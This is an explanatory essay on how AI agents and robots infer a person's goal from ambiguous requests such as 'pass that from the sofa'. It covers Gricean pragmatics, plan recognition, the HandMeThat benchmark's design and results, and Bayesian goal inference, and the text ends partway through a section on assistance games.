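# Inferring a person's goal from an ambiguous instruction, and what changes when an agent is told it

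## What an assistant has to work out from a request

People who ask for help usually leave part of what they want unsaid, and the helper has to infer the rest. So does a language agent, a system that reads instructions in ordinary language and carries them out through a series of actions, such as moving a robot's arm or editing files on a computer. The instructions it receives are often ambiguous, meaning that their words fit several outcomes, only some of which the speaker wants. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. Some build agents that explicitly represent and infer the person's goal, some expect capable general-purpose models to manage without a separate mechanism for this, and others have the agent ask.

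In an example from *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a woman tidying a room has put several books into a box and asks a household robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her request names an action and a place, but identifies the object only as "that". The robot hears only the request and has to infer her subgoal and her goal. Her subgoal, the part of the work she wants help with now, is to be handed a book. Her goal, the overall state she is working towards, is to have all the books in the box.

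Suppose the sofa holds a cushion, a coat, a television remote and one book. The request fits all four, so the assistant has to rely mostly on context to narrow the choice. For several minutes, the woman has handled only books and put them all in the same box. People who tidy tend to group similar things, so she more likely wants to box all the books than some arbitrary set of objects. If she had spent those minutes hanging coats on hooks, the same sentence would have been a request for the coat.

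The robot needs to know only enough about her goal to identify the subgoal. Whether she is boxing the books to sell them or to move house, the right response is the same. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022), a benchmark of household requests much like this one, therefore scores a robot on whether it achieves the subgoal.

### Why speakers leave things out

The woman could have asked for the paperback beside the cushion and explained that it belongs in the box with the others, but hardly anyone talks like that. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic explanation. Grice held that conversation is normally cooperative, with each person expecting the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that stage. From this he derived several maxims, including that speakers should be brief and give as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. He had some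 doubt about the maxim against giving too much information, since doing so might merely waste time, but he noted that extra detail can also mislead a hearer who looks for a point in it.

He found the same expectations in physical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later. A speaker can therefore leave out whatever the task already makes clear. The woman says "that" because a helper who has been watching should know what the job needs next.

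Her brevity is also a clue. If she had wanted the coat after a long run of books, she would probably have said "coat", because she could have foreseen that saying "that" would mislead. Working out what a speaker means from their choice of these words over others is called pragmatic inference.

Grice's maxims mostly concern what the speaker should do. The psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined effort. On this view, a rough phrase can be efficient even when it is not quite good enough, because the listener can query or complete it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a speaker who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner and called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a questioning tone to invite the partner to object if the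 description failed. They argue that people aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", and that people rely throughout on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both hold and take each other to hold.

Some evidence counts against the collaborative version. Davies (2006) coded a set of dialogues for how much effort each person put into their utterances, then statistically tested hypotheses based on the rival principles. The results most strongly supported the hypothesis that speakers minimise their own effort rather than joint effort. If the woman said "that" because it was easy, without considering whether the robot could resolve it, her choice of words is weaker evidence than the argument about the coat assumed. An agent that treats every short request as carefully worded will be too confident in its interpretation.

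Her assumption about common ground can also be false. A robot that has just entered the room saw none of the books go into the box. For that robot, the request is underspecified, meaning it omits information the robot needs to do what she intends.

### What context can and cannot settle

Some ambiguous requests can be resolved with little reasoning about the person who made them. Wan, Wu and colleagues discuss SayCan, an earlier system that uses a language model to judge which of a robot's skills would help with an instruction. The most ambiguous request they credit it with solving comes from someone who has spilled a drink and wants something to clean it up. A sponge is the only cleaning tool in the room, so the robot can work out what is needed from what is there. The request for "that" from the sofa is harder, because a person might want any of the four objects on it, and only her earlier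 actions suggest that she means the book.

Now suppose there are two books on the sofa. Her instruction fits both, and the robot cannot tell which one she means. The ambiguity is harmless because she wants all the books in the box, so either will do.

In another version of the scene, every book is in the box, and a roll of tape and a marker pen are on the sofa. She will want to seal the box and label it, and she could do either first. Even if the robot has watched everything, understood her goal perfectly and reasoned well about her choice of words, it has no grounds for preferring the tape to the pen. If the two are equally likely, a guess will be right half the time. To do better, the robot needs new evidence, which it could get by waiting to see what she does or by asking her.

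So a robot may pick up the wrong object because it failed to use the available evidence, as in the scene with the single book, or because there wasn't enough evidence for even better reasoning to help, as with the tape and the pen.

### Recognising the plan behind a question

Researchers were working on this problem long before language models. From the mid-1970s, a common view in language processing was that a speaker is carrying out a plan, the utterance is one of the actions in it, and the hearer has to work out the plan. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), developed this view in enough detail to run as a program, which they tested by having it simulate the clerk at a railway information desk.

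*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) analyzes a passenger's question to a clerk at a Toronto train station: "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The clerk expects people at the desk to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. Only departing trains have destinations other than Toronto, so the clerk infers that this passenger must want to board. The clerk then looks for obstacles in that plan. The passenger evidently knows the time but probably does not know where the train leaves from, so the clerk answers, "Gate 8."

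The passenger never asked about a gate. The clerk inferred a plan from the passenger's words, then worked out what the plan was missing, and the robot gets from "that" to the book in much the same way. This approach also explains why "Could you pass that?" is a request, even though it is literally a question about the robot's abilities. One rule of thumb in the 1978 paper is that an interpretation is probably wrong, or has not gone far enough, if it has the speaker trying to bring about something that is already true. The woman already knows that the robot can pass things, so she must want something further, and the obvious candidate is the object.

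Perrault and colleagues also considered a case in which the clerk can't infer the person's goal. Someone who asks "When is the Windsor train?" could be travelling to Windsor or meeting a train from there, and the clerk can't tell which. The clerk therefore suspends the inference and asks, "The train to Windsor?"

The railway desk was an easy setting for this method because it offered only two goals. The goal space, which is the set of goals a person might have in a given setting, is far larger in a house. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, judged Allen's method unworkable in larger domains because there were too many hypotheses to search, and noted that it handled only a single utterance. Blaylock illustrates the difficulty with the question "Do you have a watch?" Someone who has just glanced at a bare wrist wants the time. Someone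 arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear wants the brand, and someone trapped in a fire and collecting parts for an escape device wants a yes or no.

Blaylock also separates two situations that the example of the woman with the box combines. While she puts books away, she is not trying to tell anyone anything, and the robot infers her plan as if watching through a keyhole. Her actions are honest evidence, but she did not arrange them for the robot's benefit. When she speaks, she means the robot to understand what she is after, and she keeps her sentence short. Later researchers formalized the first kind of inference as inverse planning, which infers a goal by working out which goals would make the observed actions sensible.

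### Instructions, intentions and preferences

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Much of it concerns systems that might pursue the wrong aims, but an agent that tries to do what someone wants can still misread what they want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an agent might follow, three of which apply to the sofa example. An agent that follows instructions does what the person tells it to do, and could hand over the cushion without disobeying. An agent that follows intentions does what she means, and brings the book. An agent that follows revealed preferences does what her behaviour shows she prefers, so it might start fetching books before she says anything. Gabriel calls the difference between following instructions and following intentions the instruction-intention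 gap, and suggests that closing it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and practices that give words their implied meaning.

Watching behaviour does not solve the problem. Gabriel cites the old difficulty that many different goals would make the same behaviour the best thing to do. Putting three books in a box is equally consistent with wanting every book boxed, wanting a clear table, or wanting to be rid of those three books in particular. Her request and her behaviour each help to interpret the other.

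Understanding a person's intentions correctly would still not settle what an agent should do. Gabriel points out that intentions can be misinformed or harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar criticism of preferences and adds that they may be underspecified, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that they are at best proxies for a person's values. These problems matter little when the request is about a book on a sofa, but when a request could hurt someone, a perfect understanding of the speaker's intention might be a reason to refuse.

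### Finding out why an agent fails

A robot that brings the cushion has failed, but it may have understood the woman. Knowing how researchers build and test such agents helps explain what else could have gone wrong.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. It is usually a trained neural network. The robot's policy takes in a description of the room, a record of what the woman has done and the sentence she spoke, and it produces an action such as walking to the sofa. One way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which starts with demonstrations, or records of an expert doing the task properly. The expert can be a person or a planning program. Training then adjusts the policy to copy the expert's actions as closely as it can.

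The policy also has to link words to particular objects, places and actions in its surroundings, so that "sofa" leads it to this sofa and "pass" to a sequence of movements it can perform. Robotics researchers call this grounding. (Clark and Brennan use the same word for something else, the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other.)

The usual measure of performance is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent achieves what the person asked for. It doesn't show why the agent failed in the other episodes. The robot may have thought the woman was collecting cushions when she wanted a book. It may have known she wanted a book but gone to the wrong piece of furniture, or found the book and never brought it back. If some episodes resemble the one with the tape and the pen, no agent working from the same evidence could reach 100 per cent.

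An oracle experiment separates some of these causes. The experimenter gives the agent a fact it normally has to infer, called oracle information, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot succeeds in 30 of 100 episodes when it has only the woman's actions and words. It succeeds in 45 when it is also told that her goal is to have all the books in the box, and in 70 when it is told instead that she wants to be handed a book. Knowing the goal adds 15 successes and knowing the subgoal adds 40, which suggests that much of the robot's difficulty was in working out from the goal which step she wanted next. The remaining 30 failures have some other cause, perhaps in grounding or in carrying out the task.

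The gain from telling the robot the subgoal is only a rough measure of how often it misread the woman. If the robot misreads her and would have dropped the book anyway, the episode still fails when it is told the subgoal, so the gain understates the misreadings. The gain can also overstate them, because a precise subgoal may tell the robot which kind of object to look for and so do part of the grounding. The gain also depends on whether the agent can use what it is told. A policy that never saw such information in training may ignore it, and a small gain would then show very little about whether the missing knowledge mattered. In HandMeThat, Wan and colleagues addressed this last problem by training versions of the same network with the goal or the subgoal included as a logical formula.

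## The HandMeThat benchmark and how it makes instructions ambiguous

A program generates every HandMeThat episode, so the goal and subgoal are known. The program starts from a goal, simulates a person working towards it for a while, picks the subgoal she wants help with, and then writes her instruction. The robot gets the instruction and a record of her actions, and has to infer the subgoal. The choices Wan and colleagues made in writing the program affect how hard this is, and therefore what a success rate on the benchmark means.

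### From an empty room to a request

The program first creates a room with one of each fixed location, so the same room has a sofa, a stove, a bed, a toilet and a pool. Then it adds up to three of each kind of movable object and places each one somewhere plausible. Fruit can be on the table or in the refrigerator, for example, but not in the bathtub. *Supplementary Material for HandMeThat*, by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, gives an average of 230 objects per room, of about 110 kinds. The robot reads a description of the room, without pictures, and types commands.

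The program next generates a goal by filling in one of 69 templates, which are written in formal logic with blanks for kinds of object. Wan and colleagues adapted the templates from BEHAVIOR-100, an earlier benchmark of 100 household activities that people annotated by hand, after dropping duplicates and activities that did not suit their simulator. The template for boxing up books amounts to "there is a box, and every [paper product] is in it", and the program fills the blank with books, newspapers, paintings or something else of that type. Many templates have several blanks, so the 69 yield more than 300,000 different goals.

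A planning program then works out an efficient plan to achieve the goal. The simulated person follows the plan and stops at a random point. The full plan averages about 25 actions, and the robot sees about 15 of them before the person asks for help.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants every apple sliced and in a jar. One apple is already sliced, and she puts it in the jar. She then takes the other from the refrigerator and puts it on the table. The program stops her after eight of her fifteen actions, just before she would go to the sink for the knife. She decides that she wants the knife and says, "Bring me that!"

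The robot then takes its turn, given the list of her eight actions, her sentence and a description of the room. In the fully observable version of the task, the description covers every object. In the partially observable version, it covers only what is at the robot's location, so the robot has to move around and open cupboards to find the rest. The robot can move, pick things up, hand them over, and heat, cool, slice or clean them. After every action, the program checks whether the person has what she asked for.

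She can make three types of request: bring her something, move something to a place, or change an object's state, for instance by cleaning it. The first two types make up nearly all of the original 10,000 episodes.

### How the program chooses a subgoal

The simulated person asks for an object by description, such as a large ceramic plate, and any object that fits will do. The program doesn't have her want only plate number 93, because no real person would ask for a plate that way. Wan and colleagues call the request for one particular object a grounded subgoal, and the description a lifted subgoal.

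To choose among the possible descriptions, the program weighs how much help each would bring against how long it is. The help, U, is a number of actions. The program counts the actions she still needs to reach her goal, then works out how many she would need after receiving an object that fits the description, averaging over all the objects that fit. U is the difference. The length, c, is the number of descriptive terms. The probability that she chooses subgoal m is then proportional to

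exp[3U(m) − 1.5c(m)]

For the woman with the apples, Wan and colleagues list these scores, where the score is the expression in the square brackets:

| What she might ask for | Help (U) | Terms (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knife in the sink | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Something in the sink | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| An apple | −1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| A sliced apple | −1 | 2 | −6 |
| The bowl in the sink | −1 | 2 | −6 |

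The knife saves her three actions, so its score is 3 × 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 6. The sink holds the knife and a bowl. The bowl would set her back by one action, presumably because she would have to put it down again, so "something in the sink" saves her one action on average and scores 3 × 1 − 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The scores differ by 4.5, and e to the power 4.5 is about 90, so she is about 90 times as likely to want the knife in the sink as to want just anything from it.

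Wan and colleagues chose the constants 3 and 1.5 to make the requests vary in length, rather than deriving them from observations of people. They compare the values to one particular person's habits in asking for help.

### How the program chooses the words

The human's instruction may omit any of the terms that describe the subgoal, sometimes reducing the description to "that". The program decides how much to omit using a Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical model of pragmatic inference in which speaker and listener each reason about the other.

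The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out whatever the sentence does not fit and otherwise goes by how likely each meaning was beforehand. A speaker then prefers sentences that lead this listener to the right meaning, and prefers short ones. In HandMeThat, the probability that she uses sentence u for meaning m is proportional to

exp{2[log L(m | u) − c(u)]}

where L(m | u) is the probability the listener gives to the right meaning, and c(u) is the number of descriptive terms in the sentence. This is the same as squaring the listener's probability and multiplying by e to the power −2c. Last, a more sophisticated listener hears the sentence and works backwards, giving more weight to the meanings for which this speaker would probably have used it.

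Wan, Wu and colleagues use a scene to show what the model adds. A room has books in several places but only one coat, which is on the sofa beside one of the books. Both the book and the coat would help the woman with her goal, and she says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" They argue that she must mean the book, because she would need to specify which book she wanted but could have just asked for the coat.

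One round of the model can be done by hand. Suppose there is one other book, on a shelf, the three objects are equally likely initially, and she has three sentences to choose from for each object on the sofa. "That from the sofa" fits two objects, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one half. "The book" also fits two, and "the coat" fits only one.

| She wants | She could say | Literal listener's probability | Terms | Weight | Probability she says it |
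|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book on the sofa | "that from the sofa" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.393 |
| | "the book" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.393 |
| | "the book from the sofa" | 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.213 |
| The coat | "that from the sofa" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.180 |
| | "the coat" | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.722 |
| | "the coat from the sofa" | 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.098 |

Each weight is the listener's probability squared, times e to the power −2c. Dividing each weight by the total for its object gives the last column. A woman who wants the book says "that from the sofa" 39 per cent of the time, and a woman who wants the coat says it only 18 per cent of the time, because "the coat" is just as short and is unambiguous. A listener who hears "that from the sofa" therefore gives the book a probability of 0.393 / (0.393 + 0.180), or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the literal listener.

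The model can repeat the process with a speaker who anticipates this cleverer listener. If the other book has matching descriptions (such as "that from the shelf"), the probability of the book rises to about 0.85 after a second round and 0.96 after a third. HandMeThat uses ten rounds and takes the sentence from the tenth speaker.

The result depends a good deal on what else she could have said and the penalty for saying it. If she could also have said just "that", which has no descriptive terms and so no penalty, one round of reasoning gives the book a probability of only 0.60. The size of the penalties matters even more. The apple example gives every term a penalty of one, but the supplement assigns one to a broad class such as food, two to a narrower one such as fruit, and three to a specific kind such as apple. If "book" and "coat" each have a penalty of three in the table above, the book's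 probability is 0.51. With a penalty that high, she would rarely name the coat, so the fact that she didn't is hardly evidence against it.

Finally, the program turns its choice into English with a small set of templates. It picks "bring", "hand" or "give", adds the remaining terms, and sometimes puts "please" or "can you" in front.

### The four levels

Wan and colleagues sort the episodes into four levels by comparing sets of grounded subgoals, which for requests to bring something are just sets of objects:

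- A(u) is everything that fits the words of her sentence.
- A(m) is everything that fits the subgoal she has in mind, and so everything she would accept.
- A(G) is everything that would bring her closer to her goal.
- A(r) is everything that fits the most probable reading of her sentence, according to the listener in the tenth round of the model.

| Level | Condition | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
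| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | The words alone |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | The words and her goal |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | The words, her goal and the reasons for her wording |
| 4 | A(m) is a smaller set inside A(r) | Something more, such as an answer to a question |

At Level 1, she asks for the book from the sofa, and there is only one book there, so the robot just has to find it and bring it. At Level 2, she says "that from the sofa", and only one of the four objects there, the book, would help her. The scene with the useful coat is Level 3. Both the book and the coat would serve her goal, so the robot has to choose by considering what she would have said if she had wanted the coat.

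At Level 4, even that is not enough. Wan, Wu and colleagues give the example of someone packing a picnic who needs one more piece of fruit, when the refrigerator holds several kinds. Any of them would complete the picnic, but she may want an apple. If the robot brings a banana, the benchmark counts it as a failure because the program tests for the subgoal she had in mind. A Level 4 episode is therefore stricter than the example of the two books on the sofa, where either book would do.

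The conditions for Levels 2 and 3 refer to her actual goal, whether or not the robot could have inferred it from what it saw. If she has taken only two or three actions, dozens of goals may fit them, but the episode can still count as Level 2 because someone who knew her goal would know what she was asking for.

### Scoring

A robot earns 100 points for achieving the subgoal and loses one point for each action it takes, except looking around and checking what it is holding. After 40 actions, the episode ends in failure. A robot that brings the right object in four actions scores 96, and one that keeps trying and never succeeds scores −40.

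Wan, Wu and colleagues object that these rules reward trial and error. Fetching an object usually takes four or five actions, so a robot with no idea what the woman meant could hand her eight or more objects before it ran out of actions. If the fifth object were right, the robot would still score between 75 and 80. Their own experiments allow one attempt of four or five actions. The people and the hand-coded program in the original experiments also had only one attempt, although the trained networks had all 40 actions.

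The average scores also depend on how failures are scored. In the first version of the benchmark, each failure by the hand-coded program counts as −40. In the second, the program stops after its one attempt and loses only a few points. Its average on Level 2 rose from −1.9 to 59.5 between the versions, but the second figure would have been about 47 if failures had still counted as −40. Success rates are not affected by this change in scoring.

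### Version 2

Wan and colleagues released a second version in 2023 to address two faults in the first. The first version had only about 120 training episodes for each goal template, and some of its episodes were impossible to solve. In their example, a person is packing a fruit and a drink for a picnic and has so far handled only fruit. An observer can only guess whether she wants milk or juice next, as with the choice between the tape and the pen.

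Version 2 keeps 25 of the 69 templates, all of which require only picking objects up and putting them somewhere, with no slicing, heating or cleaning. The person only asks the robot to bring her something. The number of episodes rises to 116,146, or roughly 5,000 per template. The program also follows new rules that stop her actions at a point where the earlier ones make her next subgoal predictable, rather than at any point. In the picnic example, that presumably means letting her handle some of the drinks first.

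Level 2 has 78,488 episodes and Level 3 has 28,343, while Level 1 has 4,008 and Level 4 has 5,307, so an average over all episodes would mostly reflect Level 2. The levels differ in their goals as well as their ambiguity. Wan and colleagues say Level 2 contains many tasks with relatively simple goals because they did not make each goal equally common at every level. A drop in success from Level 2 to Level 3 may therefore have more than one cause.

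### How people and a simple rule perform

Wan and colleagues tried the benchmark on people, whom they introduced beforehand to the possible locations, objects and tasks. They also wrote a program, the heuristic, that follows one rule: people tend to ask for the same kinds of things they have just been handling. The heuristic has some help. It knows the state of every object and the logical form of the sentence, and a planner carries out its choice, so its only decision is which object to pick. These are the percentages of episodes in which each succeeded:

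| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, people, full view | 92 | 80 | 36 | 16 |
| Version 1, people, partial view | 76 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Version 1, heuristic, full view | 94.9 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| Version 2, people, full view | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Version 2, people, partial view | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Version 2, heuristic, full view | 100 | 64.0 | 39.2 | 29.2 |

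The human figures are rough. Those for version 1 come from 25 episodes per level in each setting, so the 36 per cent at Level 3 represents nine successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 55 per cent. Version 2 must have used a different sample size, since 30 per cent of 25 is 7.5 episodes. The heuristic's figures are much more precise because they come from far more episodes.

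Even so, the large differences are informative. People did well when the instruction was clear or when the goal settled its meaning, and poorly when they also had to reason about the speaker's wording. In version 1, they failed nearly two thirds of the fully visible Level 3 episodes, although in principle those episodes have an answer. A partial view also lowered their success rate in version 1, even at Level 1, where the instruction was unambiguous, so some of those failures must have come from not finding the object.

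In version 1, people scored 80 per cent at Level 2 and the heuristic scored 28. The apple episode shows one way the heuristic can fail: she has been handling apples but wants a knife, so a program that fetches more of the same will bring the wrong thing. In version 2, the heuristic reaches 64 per cent at Level 2 and matches people at Levels 3 and 4. Both of the main changes probably helped it. Without slicing or cleaning, she no longer needs tools, and if her earlier actions have to make the next request predictable, she will often ask for another of whatever she was just carrying. Version 2 is a fairer test than version 1 because more of it can be solved, but it is also easier to pass without understanding much about what she is trying to do.

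The human scores are not an upper limit. The networks that Wan and colleagues trained without extra information did worse than people at every level, but Wan, Wu and colleagues later built a system that beat the human scores on Levels 3 and 4 of version 2. That system had learned from about 100,000 episodes made by the same generator. The people had been given an introduction, but could not know how often the simulated person wants, for example, an apple rather than a banana.

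### When the speaker assumes too much

Wan and colleagues point out a flaw in their model of the speaker. When she predicts how the robot will interpret her words, she assumes that it already knows her goal. In the apple episode, she says "that" because a listener who knows she is slicing apples would think of the knife. But the robot has only seen her put one apple in a jar and another on a table, which could also mean she is storing fruit or clearing out the refrigerator.

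Some Level 3 episodes have no solution because the speaker assumes the robot knows her goal. Her instruction would be clear to a listener who did, but the robot doesn't have enough evidence to infer the goal. Wan and colleagues say that the speaker should instead reason about the range of goals the robot might infer from her actions and words, but that this calculation would be intractable with so many possible goals. Version 2 makes the next step more predictable, which should reduce the number of unsolvable episodes, but its speaker still assumes the robot knows her goal.

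Real people also make this mistake when they rely on common ground that isn't there, but they usually find out when the robot hesitates or reaches for the cushion, and they say "no, the book". The simulated woman speaks only once, so she can't correct the robot. The software lets the robot ask about an object's type, colour, size or position, but Wan and colleagues left this feature off in their experiments because the learning models of the time could not ask questions.

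### What simulated speakers leave untested

All the sentences in HandMeThat come from the same templates, and the environment has a vocabulary of 250 words. *Natural Language Instructions for Human-robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2018) presents 1,582 instructions that people wrote online to tell a robot which object on a table they meant. These are more varied than HandMeThat's, but they are paired with images rather than with a long series of earlier actions from which to infer a goal. Wan and colleagues generated HandMeThat's data because everyday dialogue is hard to collect along with a record of the physical scene.

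*CLEVRER-Humans*, a benchmark about cause and effect in videos of physical events, addresses two problems with earlier synthetic tests. Their descriptions were too similar, and their hand-written rules about what caused what did not match human judgments. HandMeThat's hand-written rules about what people want and how they talk may not match real people either. Its speaker weighs every term over ten rounds of reasoning about her listener. If real speakers mostly save themselves effort, as Davies's results suggest, a robot trained on HandMeThat will read too much into what they say.

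She also follows an efficient plan from the first step, so everything she picks up is relevant to her goal. A real person clearing a living room might stop to look at a photograph or carry a cup to the wrong room. Real people also usually look or point at something when they say "that", which would make clear what many of these requests mean. Wan and colleagues mention that their benchmark leaves out non-verbal communication.

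Some of the goals are also odd. BEHAVIOR-100 includes putting away Halloween decorations, and HandMeThat's template for this task asks for every vegetable of one kind to go in a cabinet. The program can choose broccoli as easily as pumpkins. The template for collecting aluminium cans puts every drink of one kind in the rubbish bin, and that kind can be milk. A robot trained on thousands of these episodes can learn that people throw away all their milk. A robot that relies on ordinary knowledge of households would be more likely to put the milk in the refrigerator, and would fail.

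## The case for modelling the person's goal explicitly

The woman with the box picks up books because she wants them boxed, and she says "that" because she expects the robot to know what she wants. Her goal causes both her actions and her words, but the robot can't observe it. Some researchers conclude that an agent should represent the goal explicitly. It should work out how well each possible goal explains everything it has seen and heard, and then decide how to help.

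This view also has supporters outside household robotics. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that workplace AI systems should keep an explicit representation of people's goals, because a prompt rarely explains why someone is doing a task. People would state some of these goals and the system would infer others. The system would also have to keep updating this representation, since goals are partly hidden and change over time. Wan, Wu and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis when they built their system for HandMeThat.

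### Combining actions and words

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how to combine the two kinds of clue. Let g be a goal, π the person's plan for reaching it, a her actions so far and u her instruction. The probability of a goal and plan, given the evidence, is proportional to the probability of all four occurring together:

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × P(a | g, π) × P(u | g, π, a)

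Two assumptions simplify this. One is that each goal comes with a single plan. The other is that her goal and plan account for any connection between her words and her earlier actions. The formula then becomes

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | g, π)

The three terms are the goal's prior probability, the likelihood of her actions given the goal, and the likelihood of her instruction given the goal and plan. The agent multiplies them for each possible goal, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one.

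Suppose the sofa holds two books, a cushion, a coat and a remote control, and there are more books on a shelf across the room. The robot initially considers two goals equally likely. Under goal A, the woman wants every book in the box, and under goal B, she wants the sofa clear. She first picks up a book from the sofa. If she wanted the books, she would probably start with the nearest ones, so assume this action has a probability of 0.8. If she wanted a clear sofa, she would be equally likely to start with any of the five objects, two of which are books, so the probability is 0.4. After seeing her pick up the book, the robot should therefore consider A twice as likely as B.

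Then she says, "Can you get the rest?" Someone collecting books would more probably have said "the other books", so let the probability of her words be 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B. Her words favour B by three to one. The products are

- A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04
- B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

and B's probability is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. A robot that only watched would have given A a probability of about 0.67, and a robot that only listened would have given B 0.75. No rule says that words outrank actions or the reverse. Each counts for as much as it helps to tell the goals apart.

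The second assumption can fail. If the woman hasn't noticed the books on the shelf, that alone could explain both why she started at the sofa and why she said "the rest". Multiplying the two likelihoods would then count one fact twice.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To estimate how likely an action is under a given goal, the agent needs a model of how people act. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) bases its model on the expectation that people choose fairly efficient ways of getting what they want. A planning program can calculate what someone with a particular goal would do. Inverse planning does this for each possible goal and compares the results with what the person did.

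People are not perfectly efficient, so the model includes some noise. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. β sets how efficient she is in the model. An action that adds one step to the journey is about 37 per cent as likely as the best action if β is 1, and about 5 per cent as likely if β is 3. If β is 0, she acts at random and her behaviour gives no evidence about her goal.

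Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. The viewers judged a figure's goal, either as it moved or afterwards, or predicted where it would go next. Inverse planning accounted well for their answers, but how well a model did depended on the kinds of goals it allowed. For example, a woman who turns and runs back the way she came may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be off to her next errand. A model in which everyone has one fixed destination can't represent either explanation. Baker and colleagues point out that the method needs strong prior knowledge of what people's goals are like.

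Plan recognition, the older field to which the railway clerk belongs, arrived at much the same method. Most earlier programs needed a library of the plans people might follow. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed in 2010 that ordinary planning software could do without one, given a list of possible goals and a description of what actions do. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the costs gives the likelihood:

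P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [cost with O − cost without O])

In their main example, someone walks across a grid towards one of six marked squares, with straight moves costing 1 and diagonal moves √2. After six steps, reaching square A costs about 3.2 more with the observed path than without it. For square C, the difference is about 0.8. If β is 1, the path is about 7.5 times as likely if the goal is C as it is if the goal is A. The walker wasn't taking a shortest route to any of the squares. Ramírez and Geffner's method from the previous year accepted only goals for which the observed actions could belong to an optimal plan, so it would have ruled out all six.

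The calculation requires solving two planning problems per goal. In one of their tests, with 20 possible goals, the fastest planner took about 53 seconds to solve all 40 problems. At that rate, checking the 300,000 goals in the first version of HandMeThat would take about nine days for each request.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work of inferring a goal by modelling a person who replans as she goes. Each time she acts, the program extends its existing guesses about her goal and plan instead of starting again. It can also recognise her goal when she backtracks or fails, which matters because people who are failing often need help.

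Some evidence suggests that this kind of inference helps real people. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), a robot predicted its human partner's next goal from the partner's movements and adjusted its own plan to suit. The teams performed better, and the people in them thought so too. However, the study did not test inference from ambiguous instructions.

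### Adding the instruction

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) added language and compared the result with human judgment. They used a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a person and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four coloured gems. Doors block some routes, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The robot can fetch keys and open doors, but only the person can pick up a gem.

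In one scene, the person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She can reach the green gem without help, so she would not need to ask if she wanted that one. The red gem is closer to a red door. Her request therefore suggests that she wants the yellow or the blue gem, and her later movements show which one.

The researchers showed scenes like this to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions and half of whom did not. At several points in each scene, the viewers marked the gems they thought the team might be after. The model did the same calculation with and without the words. These are the average probabilities that each gave to the correct gem:

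| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped most at the start, when there was no other evidence of the person's goal, and made almost no difference by the end. A helper usually can't wait until the end, because by then the person has done the work herself.

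The model's judgments also correlated with people's, at 0.965 when both had the instructions and 0.925 when neither did. When only the people had them, the correlation was 0.87. Most of the agreement thus came from the actions, and modelling the words raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.965. Ying and colleagues tuned one setting, the amount of noise in the team's behaviour, to fit the human answers, but the correlations remained high over a wide range of values.

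### Assistance games

The viewers in that experiment only had to work out what was going on, but a helper also has to act, often before it is sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this situation in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a helper, receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows.

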